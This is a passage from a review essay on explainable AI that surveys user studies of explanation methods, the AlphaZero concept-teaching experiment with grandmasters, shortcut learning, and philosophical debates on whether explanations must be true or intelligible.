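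In the user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, judged classifiers of dog breeds. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group that the models might rely on irrelevant cues. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
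|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (a heat map) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV (importance of named concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group rejected the defective model without a warning, although heat maps and TCAV lowered its rating. Among the groups that were warned, only the one that used TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that someone has named in advance, such as stripes, so it works best for people who already know what to look for. The median ratings are rough, since the group that got a warning but no explanation gave the defective model a higher median rating than the sound one.

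People who saw influential training examples gave both models the same middling rating, so the examples didn't help them tell the two apart. Among people who were not warned, those who saw the examples were less willing to recommend the sound model than those who had no explanation. This fits Hanawa and colleagues' guess that odd examples put users off, but the ratings don't show whether oddness was the reason.

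The examples nevertheless contained evidence of the defect. When the researchers explained a defective model's prediction for an image with the cue, more of the top-ranked training images had the cue too. To find this evidence, a user would have to choose such an image and notice what the examples had in common. The images with the cue also all had the same label, so the explanation could do well on the identical class test because of the defect. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this test may give people false confidence in such a model.

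Heat maps could also mislead in the opposite direction, since in separate automatic tests they often marked the cue even when the model was sound and ignored it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unsuspected cues, and it proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation. But people may not notice a difference that a program can measure, and the user study tested whether they noticed it.

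### Influential examples with headings

A dog offered as a reason for the label "cat" may confuse people partly because nobody has told them what the dog is doing there. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, present a method that sorts influential training examples into four groups:

| Group | Label of the example | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Same | Supports it |
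| Support by contrast | Different | Supports it |
| Oppose | Different | Opposes it |
| Oppose by contrast | Same | Opposes it |

The dog belongs under "support by contrast", where the explanation becomes "this would be a dog if it looked more like these". Which groups AIDE shows depends on what the user wants to know. It shows the two supporting groups for a correct prediction, "support" and "oppose" for an ambiguous one, and all four groups for a wrong one.

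AIDE first discards every training example without unusually high influence. From the rest, it selects a small, varied set, weighting similarity to the input four times as heavily as influence. Every example it shows should therefore have mattered to the decision, but it selects them partly for plausibility. An example like the podcast announcement in the Cadillac case could be left out even if it had more influence than any of the examples shown.

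Nematov and colleagues checked faithfulness by planting labelling rules in a collection of text messages. Under one rule, most messages that had a question mark and fewer than 30 characters were labelled "spam". For new messages of this kind, 88 percent of AIDE's supporting examples followed the rule, compared with 52 percent for ordinary influence functions and 22 percent for relative influence. The planted examples had high losses, and relative influence had filtered them out as outliers. This is good evidence that a method designed to avoid strange examples can hide the real reason for a prediction.

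A user study of AIDE explanations had 33 unpaid volunteers, 16 of whom rated their knowledge of machine learning as expert or advanced. All the volunteers received explanations for one correct, one wrong and one ambiguous prediction, and rated their agreement with statements about the explanations. For the correct prediction, 88 percent of the advanced group and 87 percent of the others agreed that the explanation had helped them understand the prediction. For the wrong prediction, the figures were 88 and 67 percent.

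The separate ratings of the four groups are more informative. For the correct prediction, 100 percent of the advanced participants and 93 percent of the others found the "support" examples helpful. For "support by contrast", the figures were 75 and 67 percent. Apparently, most people can accept an example from another class as a reason if a heading explains its role, but they accept an example from the same class more readily.

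The study measured plausibility and didn't compare AIDE with other methods. Nematov and colleagues left them out because participants might have guessed which one they were supposed to prefer. That risk is real, but without a comparison the ratings can't show that AIDE is better than a plain list of influential examples. Participants also didn't have to predict the model's behavior or find a fault. People often overestimate how well they understand a complex system, so their agreement that an explanation helped is weak evidence that it did.

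A future study could run a better test by asking participants to guess why a network made a mistake and checking how often they were right. In one of the paper's examples, Nematov and colleagues made such a guess about a network that had labelled a photograph of a fish as a dog. People appeared in all the "support" and "oppose" images, so the researchers guessed that the network treated people as a sign of a dog. They then looked for other photographs of fish with people and found several that the network had also misclassified.

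### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

People tend to trust a system more when it comes with explanations. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people used a system based on Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. The explanations were in pictures, rules or ordinary language. Trust scores rose with all three formats and did not differ significantly between them. More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people saw pairs of answers from systems that search documents and write a response. One answer in each pair was objectively better, but people did not always trust that one more.

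*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a language model's self-explanation persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong. It adds that the explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful, because it may accurately describe the model's bad reasoning. A user persuaded by such an explanation is wrong about the answer but may be right about how the model reached it. Over-reliance on wrong answers therefore shows that an explanation was not useful, but it does not show that the explanation was unfaithful.

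*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared different explanations by users' accuracy and by their false trust, meaning trust in wrong answers. Among people who said they already knew the answer to a problem, the results were:

| Explanation | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of the model's answer | 76.9% | 33.3% |
| For and against the answer | 61.5% | 28.6% |
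| Summary of the reasoning trace | 79.2% | 21.4% |

These people were most accurate when they saw the solution without any explanation, presumably because they could check it themselves. The paper reports that two-sided explanations led to the best performance and the least false trust, but that isn't true of this group. The figures cover only some of the participants, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

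*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, in the hope that distrustful users will read them more critically. Earlier studies had found that people believe plausible text without checking it closely.

People's reported trust can also differ from their behavior. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the simple visible model than in the complex hidden one, but followed it no more closely. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) raises the same concern about relying on self-reports. It varies the correctness and tone of a model's written reasoning separately, to test whether people respond to the content or the delivery. The design is useful, but the paper treats reasoning as faithful if it reliably supports the answer, and reasoning can do that without describing how the model reached the answer.

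People do not always prefer the explanations that help them most. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) studied explanations of forecasts about business processes. Counterfactual explanations improved people's performance, but rule-based ones were more satisfying and easier to understand. Similarly, the participants who rated reasoning traces preferred those that were less useful for training most of the models.

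An experiment on whether faithfulness itself helps people would have to vary it while keeping plausibility the same, or the reverse. Automatic measures suggest that this is possible. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) trained image models with several methods meant to make them rely on the right evidence. Some methods made the explanations more plausible without reliably making them more faithful. Another made the models more robust against misleading cues but could make their explanations less faithful. Researchers could show people explanations from such models and compare how well people catch the models' mistakes.

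### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Most of these experiments gave people little time to learn from an explanation that they didn't understand at first. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas that even they found unnatural. AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. The researchers looked for its ideas in four steps:

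1. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers recorded its internal activity along the continuation it preferred and along worse ones.
2. They searched for a vector whose dot product with the activity was higher along the preferred continuation, keeping the vector as sparse as possible. They call such a vector a concept.
3. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that fitted the concept, and tested it on other positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.
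4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1 percent of those that were left.

The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, which differed from player to player. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random. They never named or described a concept to the players, who had to learn it from the moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

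| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away. The bishop then retreats to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so the extra bishop move is useful even though it looks wasted. White can now give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead, which would fail if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, and two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

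All four players improved, but the evidence is weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because of its small size. They add that puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely in players who routinely search for non-obvious ideas.

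The study also had no comparison group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson, or who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. The second comparison matters more, because any set of AlphaZero's moves might teach a grandmaster something. The researchers did make that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from positions chosen for a concept. But the human study doesn't show whether the same is true of grandmasters.

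The experiment measured how useful the explanations were, but it did not vary how faithful they were or require the players to describe what they had learned. The researchers themselves find the concepts hard to put into words, and one grandmaster called an idea "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution. If the improvement is real, people can learn to use an explanation before they can say why it makes sense.

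This may not apply to every strange explanation. A grandmaster can analyse AlphaZero's continuation and see why it wins, so there is something to learn. In the owl experiment, researchers read many of the number lists and still couldn't find the preference, so studying more lists would probably not help. With influential training examples, a person might learn to recognise those that teach by contrast, but practice wouldn't help them understand one that ranks high only because of an estimation error.

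### Developers, experts and people affected by a decision

A developer can test an idea that an explanation suggests. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from their own model's formula how much it added to the price for each bathroom, so they knew which apartments would expose its mistakes. Showing ordinary users the same formula made them worse at correcting the price of one of those apartments. But technical experience may not be enough. About half of the people who failed to reject the defective dog classifiers had trained models themselves. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 AI experts, who found similar training photographs significantly more useful than GradCAM, but both kinds of explanation were plausible.

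Experts can check an explanation against what they know, and chess is unusually well suited to this. Grandmasters can analyse a position for hours, and a program far stronger than they are can supply the right answer. By contrast, a doctor who gets a strange explanation for a diagnosis may have to wait months to learn whether the diagnosis was right. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they expected that only players at the frontier of human knowledge could learn these concepts. They suggest that other people might need a different kind of teaching.

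The apartment experiment started with ten examples and their true prices, and Nguyen and colleagues gave their users five practice questions with answers. A person affected by a decision usually gets one explanation and no practice. Someone refused a credit card, for example, may not find out for months whether she understood the notice correctly. In all of these studies, people judged prices, photographs, answers or chess positions in which they had no personal stake, and none of the studies measured whether an explanation helped someone contest a decision.

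An experiment with the notices from the credit example could fill part of this gap. Researchers could reject volunteers' simulated credit applications, then give one group the true notice about the car, a second the false but plausible notice about income, and a third the true notice with the change that would have led to approval. The volunteers would then spend a limited budget on improving their applications and apply again to the same scoring system. Their ratings of the notices would measure plausibility, and the share approved the second time would measure usefulness.

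## The arguments over whether an explanation must make sense to its user

Experiments can show whether an explanation helped anyone, but not whether a true explanation that helps nobody has failed. That depends on what an explanation is supposed to do. Some philosophers think it must answer a person's question in a way the person can grasp. Others think it must be true, whether or not anyone can grasp it. A more recent group doubts that people need explanations as often as others in the debate assume.

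### An answer for someone

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) calls a theory non-pragmatic if it treats an explanation as simply the correct answer to a question. A pragmatic theory treats an explanation as a good answer to give to a particular audience. If a six-year-old asks why the sky is blue and a physicist replies with the equations for the scattering of light, the physicist has explained it according to the non-pragmatic theory but not the pragmatic one.

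The best-known pragmatic theory is Bas van Fraassen's, from 1980. It treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the context determines what the asker wants to know. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) applies this tradition to AI, drawing on Tim Miller's review of social science research. In their view, a good answer to "why?" compares what happened with something that didn't, selects a few causes, and lets the asker follow up.

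Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, give a more exact definition. A system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give them information that lets them draw the inferences they need for a purpose. A man who can keep food fresh understands his fridge well enough until it breaks, when he needs someone who understands it well enough to repair it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

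1. The function of an explanation is to give its audience understanding.
2. To understand something is to be able to draw the inferences that a purpose requires.
3. Information that people can't grasp doesn't enable them to draw those inferences.
4. Therefore, information that its audience can't grasp is not a good explanation for that audience, even if it is true.

Judging explanations only by whether they make sense to their users seems to allow false ones. Nyrup and Robinson consider an AI system that predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma. The patient's relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose of an explanation were to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, the position of the stars would be a good one.

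Nyrup and Robinson accept this result but think such a case would be very unusual. The relatives presumably also want the story to be true, and giving them only a coherent story would be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative. They compare "good explanation" with "tall". Someone who is 180 cm is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but once the standard is fixed, whether a person meets it is objective.

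The reply works, but it makes truth one of the purposes an explanation should serve. In the credit example, the false notice about income would be a bad explanation because the applicant wants to know what to change, and the notice would lead her to try to change the wrong thing. The pragmatic theory therefore also requires explanations to be true for anyone who wants to know what a model did.

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, is willing to accept explanations that are not fully true. Páez argues that nobody can give a fully true causal explanation of an opaque network's decision, so insisting on one would leave people with no explanation. Science often relies on explanations that are not fully true. A subway map shows the wrong distances between stations, but passengers can rely on it because the lines, stations and connections are right.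 A simplified model of a network could likewise be what Páez, borrowing from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, calls "true enough".

A subway map will mislead a passenger who uses it to estimate a walk, though. Mittelstadt and colleagues raise this problem for simplified models of neural networks. Engineers can safely use Newton's physics because they know where it stops being accurate, but lay users usually don't know the limits of a simplified model. Páez agrees that such models must make their limitations clear and be as faithful as possible. The claim that true explanations are out of reach now looks too strong. Researchers have since worked out how a tiny network does clock arithmetic in enough detail to predict what happens when they delete parts of it, although nobody has done the same for a whole large model.

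According to Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026), a revised version of Nyrup and Robinson's pragmatic framework treats explaining as an interaction instead of a transfer of information. On this view, the quality of an explanation depends on the participants' goals, tools and context as well as on faithfulness.

### Truth first

Carl Hempel, whose account of scientific explanation dominated the mid-twentieth century, required an explanation to be true. According to Páez, Hempel considered understanding a psychological by-product that a theory of explanation could leave out. People once felt they understood burning because they believed that wood released a substance called phlogiston, but their belief did not explain fire, because phlogiston does not exist.

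The philosopher J. D. Trout later argued that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to truth, because overconfidence and hindsight can produce it just as easily as real knowledge. Applied to neural networks, the argument is:

1. An explanation of a network's decision is a claim about what produced that decision.
2. The claim is false if something else produced it.
3. People's sense of understanding is not a reliable sign of which claims are true.
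4. Therefore, researchers must test an explanation against the network, and its appeal to people should not count in the test.

The outline of a bird in a heat map can look convincing even when the network has random weights, so an explanation that looks right may not be faithful to how the network made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already know how the model works and wouldn't need the explanation. Their argument rules out judging an explanation by its appearance, but not testing it by changing the model's input.

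The truth of an explanation matters partly because a decision can have a good justification that played no role in it. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines a chess player who moves a piece to make the board look more balanced and happens to make the best move. A commentator could justify the move, but nobody should ask this player for advice. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen call the player's actual reason a motivating reason and the commentator's a normative reason. They argue that an effective explanation should give the motivating reason, and that methods applied after the decision give a normative one at most.

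Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, objects that people don't hold each other to this standard. A judge may say that she gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was sorry and she wanted to rehabilitate him. Lawyers can assess that reason without knowing what happened in her brain. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is often enough to assess an automated decision too, as long as the explanation tracks the system's behaviour. The idea comes from Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win.

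Someone who puts truth first can reply that tracking behaviour is itself a form of truth. If an explanation attributes refusals to high debt, but applicants with high debt get loans as often as anyone else, it fails Zerilli's own condition. Zerilli requires an explanation to be true of what the system does, but not of its mechanism. That may be enough for many decisions, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 shows the risk, because it fits every sum the model gets right while misdescribing how the model adds.

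The pragmatic and truth-first views are easier to combine than their defenders sometimes suggest. An explanation may need to be true of the model to count as an explanation of it, and also need to be understandable to a given person to be a good one for them. The two views conflict when nothing available is both true and understandable. Páez would then offer a simplified model with a warning about its limits, while a strict follower of Hempel would admit that there is no explanation yet. Babic and Cohen would have the lender use a simpler model from the start.

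### Purposes that may not need an explanation

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether the conflict matters as much as people think. The argument can be put in three steps:

1. People often want interpretable models for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination.
2. They can often get those things without anything that looks like an interpretation of the model.
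3. Therefore, where possible, the debate should be about those ends, with interpretability as only one possible means.

When investigating discrimination, for example, a regulator can compare a lender's refusal rates for Black and white applicants instead of reading explanations of individual refusals.

But sometimes an explanation is part of what a person is owed. Selbst and Barocas found that people want explanations partly as a matter of respect, and a good set of refusal rates gives an applicant no grounds for disputing her own case. Krishnan can allow for this, having written "often", not "always". Still, if Krishnan's argument is right, anyone who demands an explanation should be able to name a purpose that only an explanation would serve.

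Robbins thinks the demand for an explanation should depend on the decision, not on the system that makes it. A father asks his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts to dance. Similarly, Robbins would not demand explanations from a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The program recognised 93 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins argues that it can do no harm, because if the program and the operator both miss a case, the operator would have missed it without the program too. In a footnote, however, he concedes that operators might come to rely on the program and miss cases they would once have caught.

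In a later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) asks whether anyone can check the output. A biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous, so the doctor doesn't need to know why the classifier flagged it. Move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. The move looked strange or simply bad, but the rest of the game showed how good it was, without any explanation from the program.

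The biopsy example is weaker than it looks because doctors take biopsies of moles that seem suspicious. If the classifier wrongly labels a cancer harmless, there may be no biopsy to correct it. Past accuracy is reassuring only if new patients resemble the old ones, and Robbins notes that a mole classifier did worse on dark skin. He treats this as a question of performance, which doctors can answer by testing the system on more kinds of patients. That is right once somebody knows which patients to test, but an explanation that shows what the classifier relies on could help them decide. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similarly purpose-based view of medical AI, in which opacity is a problem insofar as it hinders a model's performance on new patients or good joint decisions by doctors and machines.

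Some outputs, such as the choice of the best candidate for a job, are impossible to check. The runner-up might have been better, so people assess the reasons for the choice instead. Robbins accepts that an explanation would matter here but doubts that current methods can supply a trustworthy one. Any translation of a German sentence may sound fine to someone who knows no German, and people know even less of a network's "language". Yet a traveller can test a translation by ordering what is supposedly bread and seeing what arrives. Researchers can similarly test an explanation by removing training examples and retraining the network, though this only covers the cases they try.

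Robbins's earlier paper has a further argument, named after Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, against using explainable machine learning for decisions that need explanations:

1. The explanation is useful only if a person can check that the model's reasons are acceptable.
2. To do this, the person must already know which reasons are acceptable.
3. A programmer could then write those reasons directly into an ordinary program.
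4. Therefore, such decisions don't need machine learning.

The third step is the weak one. A loan officer may know that debt and savings are acceptable reasons, and that height and race are not, without knowing how much debt should outweigh a given amount of savings. The model may have learned that balance. Robbins could answer that a list of acceptable factors is then not enough, because a harmless-looking combination of them can stand in for race. This danger is real, but it is a reason to check explanations better, and a hand-written rule can contain such a combination too.

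Robbins also discusses a reason that nobody can yet classify as acceptable. If a diagnostic model relied on a very specific eye colour, doctors could not use this to justify a diagnosis, but they could test whether that eye colour correlates with the disease. If it does, they have learned something they can use themselves, and the explanation would have been valuable even though it made no sense to them at first.

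### Following a reason and finding it natural

The pragmatic view requires an explanation to be intelligible, meaning that its audience can follow it, with help if necessary. An intelligible explanation need not be intuitive, because people can learn to follow what first struck them as strange. Students of mathematics do this all the time, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves may have done so too.

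Nyrup and Robinson have an example that separates the two. A system predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, using a simple rule: the more activity in a certain group of pixels, the more likely a jam. There are three possibilities for where the pixels are:

| Location of the pixels | Can people relate the rule to traffic? | Can they see why it would work? |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered across several cameras | No | No |
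| At the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction | Yes | Yes |
| In a car park in another part of the city | Yes | Not without more information |

The rule about the car park is easy to follow but not intuitive. It would become intuitive once a traffic engineer learned that a factory's night shift parks there and drives home past the junction, even though the model and the explanation would be the same. With the scattered pixels, more knowledge of the city wouldn't help unless someone worked out what the pixels have in common. This is close to Selbst and Barocas's distinction between inscrutable and nonintuitive models, but it adds that even a very simple rule can be impossible to relate to anything people know.

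An explanation can also feel natural without giving much understanding. Many people can say that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Páez points out that someone who knows only this can't say what a volcanic eruption on the scale of Krakatoa would do to temperatures, and so doesn't understand why the Earth is warming. Asking a user what a model would do in different circumstances would likewise show whether she has understood an explanation of it.

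If an explanation can be intelligible without being intuitive, a developer can reasonably accept a strange one and spend a week studying it. Nyrup and Robinson note that training the audience is sometimes better than changing the explanation. They also warn that tying a model too closely to familiar ideas could defeat the purpose of research, which is often to find unexpected connections.

Most people affected by a decision have little time to study an explanation of it. Páez complains that researchers have entirely neglected how much time users need to understand an explanation, and that a large review of methods contained no real experiments on it. An applicant who receives one letter and has nobody to ask can use the reason it gives only if she can follow it almost immediately. For her, there is less difference between an intelligible explanation and an intuitive one, though a sentence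 of background in the letter could still help.

It also matters who the user is. Robbins thinks the explanation should go to the person who uses the algorithm, such as a loan officer or doctor, because a loan applicant can't tell whether her debt-to-income ratio was high enough to justify a refusal. This makes sense if the aim is human control over the system, but it does little for an applicant who wants to contest the refusal, and Robbins grants that she may be owed an explanation for other reasons. An explanation could therefore be intuitive to one user and unintelligible to another, and a single rule for both would serve one of them badly.

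### A bad method or a strange model?

An explanation may look absurd because the method that produced it is faulty, which is the most obvious cause, but also because the model really works in an absurd way or has learned an odd pattern in the training data. Or the explanation may make sense to someone who knows more, like the rule about the car park.

An absurd explanation could come from a faulty explanation method or a strange model, and its strangeness alone doesn't show which. Suppose an engineer thinks a faulty method is twice as likely as a strange model. If both produce absurd explanations equally often, seeing one leaves the odds at two to one. She has learned that something is probably wrong, but not what. To find out, she needs a test that would give different results in the two cases.

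Feng and colleagues' experiment on shortened questions contains a test of whether a strange explanation comes from the model or from the explanation method. They chose which word to delete next by estimating each word's importance, and those estimates could have been bad. But the claim that the single word "did" is enough for the network to give its answer doesn't depend on the estimates, because anyone can check it by giving the network only that word. At least for this claim, then, the strangeness comes from the model rather than the method.

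One could still object that the network had never trained on one-word questions, so its behaviour on them reveals little about its normal behaviour. Carter and colleagues tested their image classifiers further by training new networks only on the few pixels that had been enough for the old ones. The new networks did almost as well on test images reduced in the same way. The meaningless-looking pixels therefore carried a real pattern that held for new images from the same collection, so the strange explanation was evidence about the data as much as about the model. A network that learns such a pattern scores well on the benchmark but may fail on photographs from elsewhere.

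Both results are old and come from networks far smaller than current ones, so they don't show how often today's models behave this way. But they are enough to show that a researcher who rejects every absurd explanation will sometimes reject a correct report of a fault.

As a possible remedy, Feng and colleagues also trained their models to be less certain about the shortened questions. The models then needed more words to give the same answer, and the fragments that remained looked more sensible to people. This raises the question of whether a model also becomes more sensible when its explanations do.

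### Better-looking explanations and the same shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. In 2026, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* tested whether training a network to have plausible explanations makes it rely less on shortcuts. The researchers pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and planted one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the cue matched the label in 95 percent of the training images.

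Because they had planted the cue, they could measure reliance on it directly. They showed the network images with only the clothing, then images with only the cue, and subtracted the two accuracies:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothing}} - A_{\text{cue}}.$$

A network that gets 50 percent right from the clothing alone and 90 percent from the cue alone scores −40 points, so it depends mainly on the cue.

They then compared four ways of training the network to use the clothing. Two acted on the explanation, one by penalising any part of the heat map that fell outside the clothing and the other by pushing the heat map to match the clothing's outline. The other two acted on the images, one by adding training images that showed only the clothing and the other by teaching the network to be unsure when the clothing was missing.

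Training on the explanation increased the share of the heat map that lay on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the cue no longer matched the label, accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points on average. Changing the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, and the network came to rely more on the clothing, although the heat maps improved less. Most of this improvement came from the images that showed only the clothing. These images worked best when the cue was the square or the background, which can be cut away, and less well when it was the tint, which also colours the clothing. Teaching the network to be unsure, which resembles Feng and colleagues' remedy, rarely helped.

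A more plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut, and it can even hide one. Before the extra training, some heat maps correctly showed that the model was relying on the coloured square. That is an absurd reason to call something a shoe, but a developer could have seen from those maps exactly what was wrong. Training the heat map to highlight the shoe instead may remove this warning while the model keeps relying on the square.

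In one case, with the square at 95 percent, combining all four methods made the network more accurate and less dependent on the square. Its heat maps became more plausible but less faithful. The researchers think the explanation shifted further towards the clothing than the network's behaviour did. They compare this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target.

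The images were artificial, and plausibility was measured by agreement with the outline of the clothing, not by the judgment of real users. The researchers accept that this kind of training can help when the target explanation reflects real causes. The result also doesn't mean that a plausible explanation is a bad sign.

### Causes that do not answer the question

An explanation can correctly name a cause and still not answer the question the person meant to ask. Someone who asks "Why did you close the window?" may want to know why you closed the window rather than the door, or why the window couldn't stay open. Philosophers call an answer to "why this rather than that?" a contrastive explanation.

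Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example from Miller in which someone identifies an insect with six legs and four wings as a bee. It is a bee rather than a fly because it has four wings, while flies have two, and it is a bee rather than a spider because it has wings and only six legs. A heat map or a list of scores gives each feature a single importance, so it can't provide both explanations.

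The same is true of training examples. Imagine a language model that can answer a question about where Cadillac started with Detroit, Chicago or Paris. We retrain it without a list of American cities, then without an article about Cadillac. If $P$ is a probability before the removal and $P'$ the probability afterwards, the contrastive effect of a passage on answer $a$ rather than $b$ is

$$C(a, b) = \log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} - \log\frac{P'(a)}{P'(b)}.$$

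With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Removed passage | Detroit | Chicago | Paris | Effect on Detroit rather than Chicago | Effect on Detroit rather than Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | | |
| List of American cities | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% | 0 | 3 |
| Article about Cadillac | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 1 | 1 |

Removing the list lowers the probability of "Detroit" the most, so an ordinary ranking by influence would put the list first. The list is a cause of the answer, but it favours Detroit and Chicago equally, so it explains only why the model chose an American city. A user who wonders why the model didn't answer "Chicago" needs the article. Outliers that influence almost every prediction of an image classifier have a similar defect as explanations.

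Someone who asks for a contrastive explanation usually has a particular alternative in mind, and a tool could let her choose it. The explanation therefore need not be arbitrary, even though many alternatives are possible. This is one reason Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations to be interactive.

Contrast also helps with the model that learned to prefer owls. Its teacher had an owl prompt when it wrote the lists of numbers the model trained on, which explains why this student prefers owls and the control student doesn't. "It trained on lists of numbers" can't explain the difference, because both students did.

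Páez complains that researchers often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. A contrastive explanation answers "Why did you refuse me rather than accept me?" with a fact about what happened, while a counterfactual one answers "What would have made you accept me?" with something that didn't happen. The refused credit applicant might also have passed with a perfect payment record. But her record was already better than the average for people who just passed, so it is hardly the reason she failed and they didn't. The age of her car is a much better answer to the contrastive question.

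### True of the model, true of the world

People may understand a true explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that "explanation" in this field means an account of how a model works, not of how the world works. A lender may truthfully tell an applicant that her old car lowered her score, but that doesn't show that old cars make people miss payments.

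It might seem that the gap would close if the model were accurate enough. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that it would not:

1. A test of reliability compares the model's predictions with what happens in the world.
2. A test of faithfulness compares the explanation with the model.
3. Neither test compares how the model works with how the world works.
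4. Therefore, even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model does not establish how the world works.

Suppose a network predicts what schoolchildren will write when they add two numbers, and the children always add correctly by carrying. The network could get every prediction right by estimating the size of the sum and looking up the last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds. A faithful explanation of the network would describe the estimate and the lookup, so it would be wrong as an account of how the children add.

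A defender of such models could reply that accurate predictions are a kind of knowledge. Oh and Jin agree, as long as the claim is only that the prediction is likely to be right. They object when a scientist also claims that the mechanism found in the model exists in the world. That claim needs evidence from outside the model, such as an experiment on what the model predicts. In the children's case, watching them write down the 1 would be enough.

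Explanations of models can still be a source of hypotheses about how the world works, and Robbins likewise sees this as their main value. An unexpected feature that helps a model recognise skin cancer could be worth testing even if the explanation describes the model imperfectly. A strange explanation may be more useful here than an intuitive one, which would mostly repeat what doctors already believe.

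The explanation a developer most needs can be false about the world, as with the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk.
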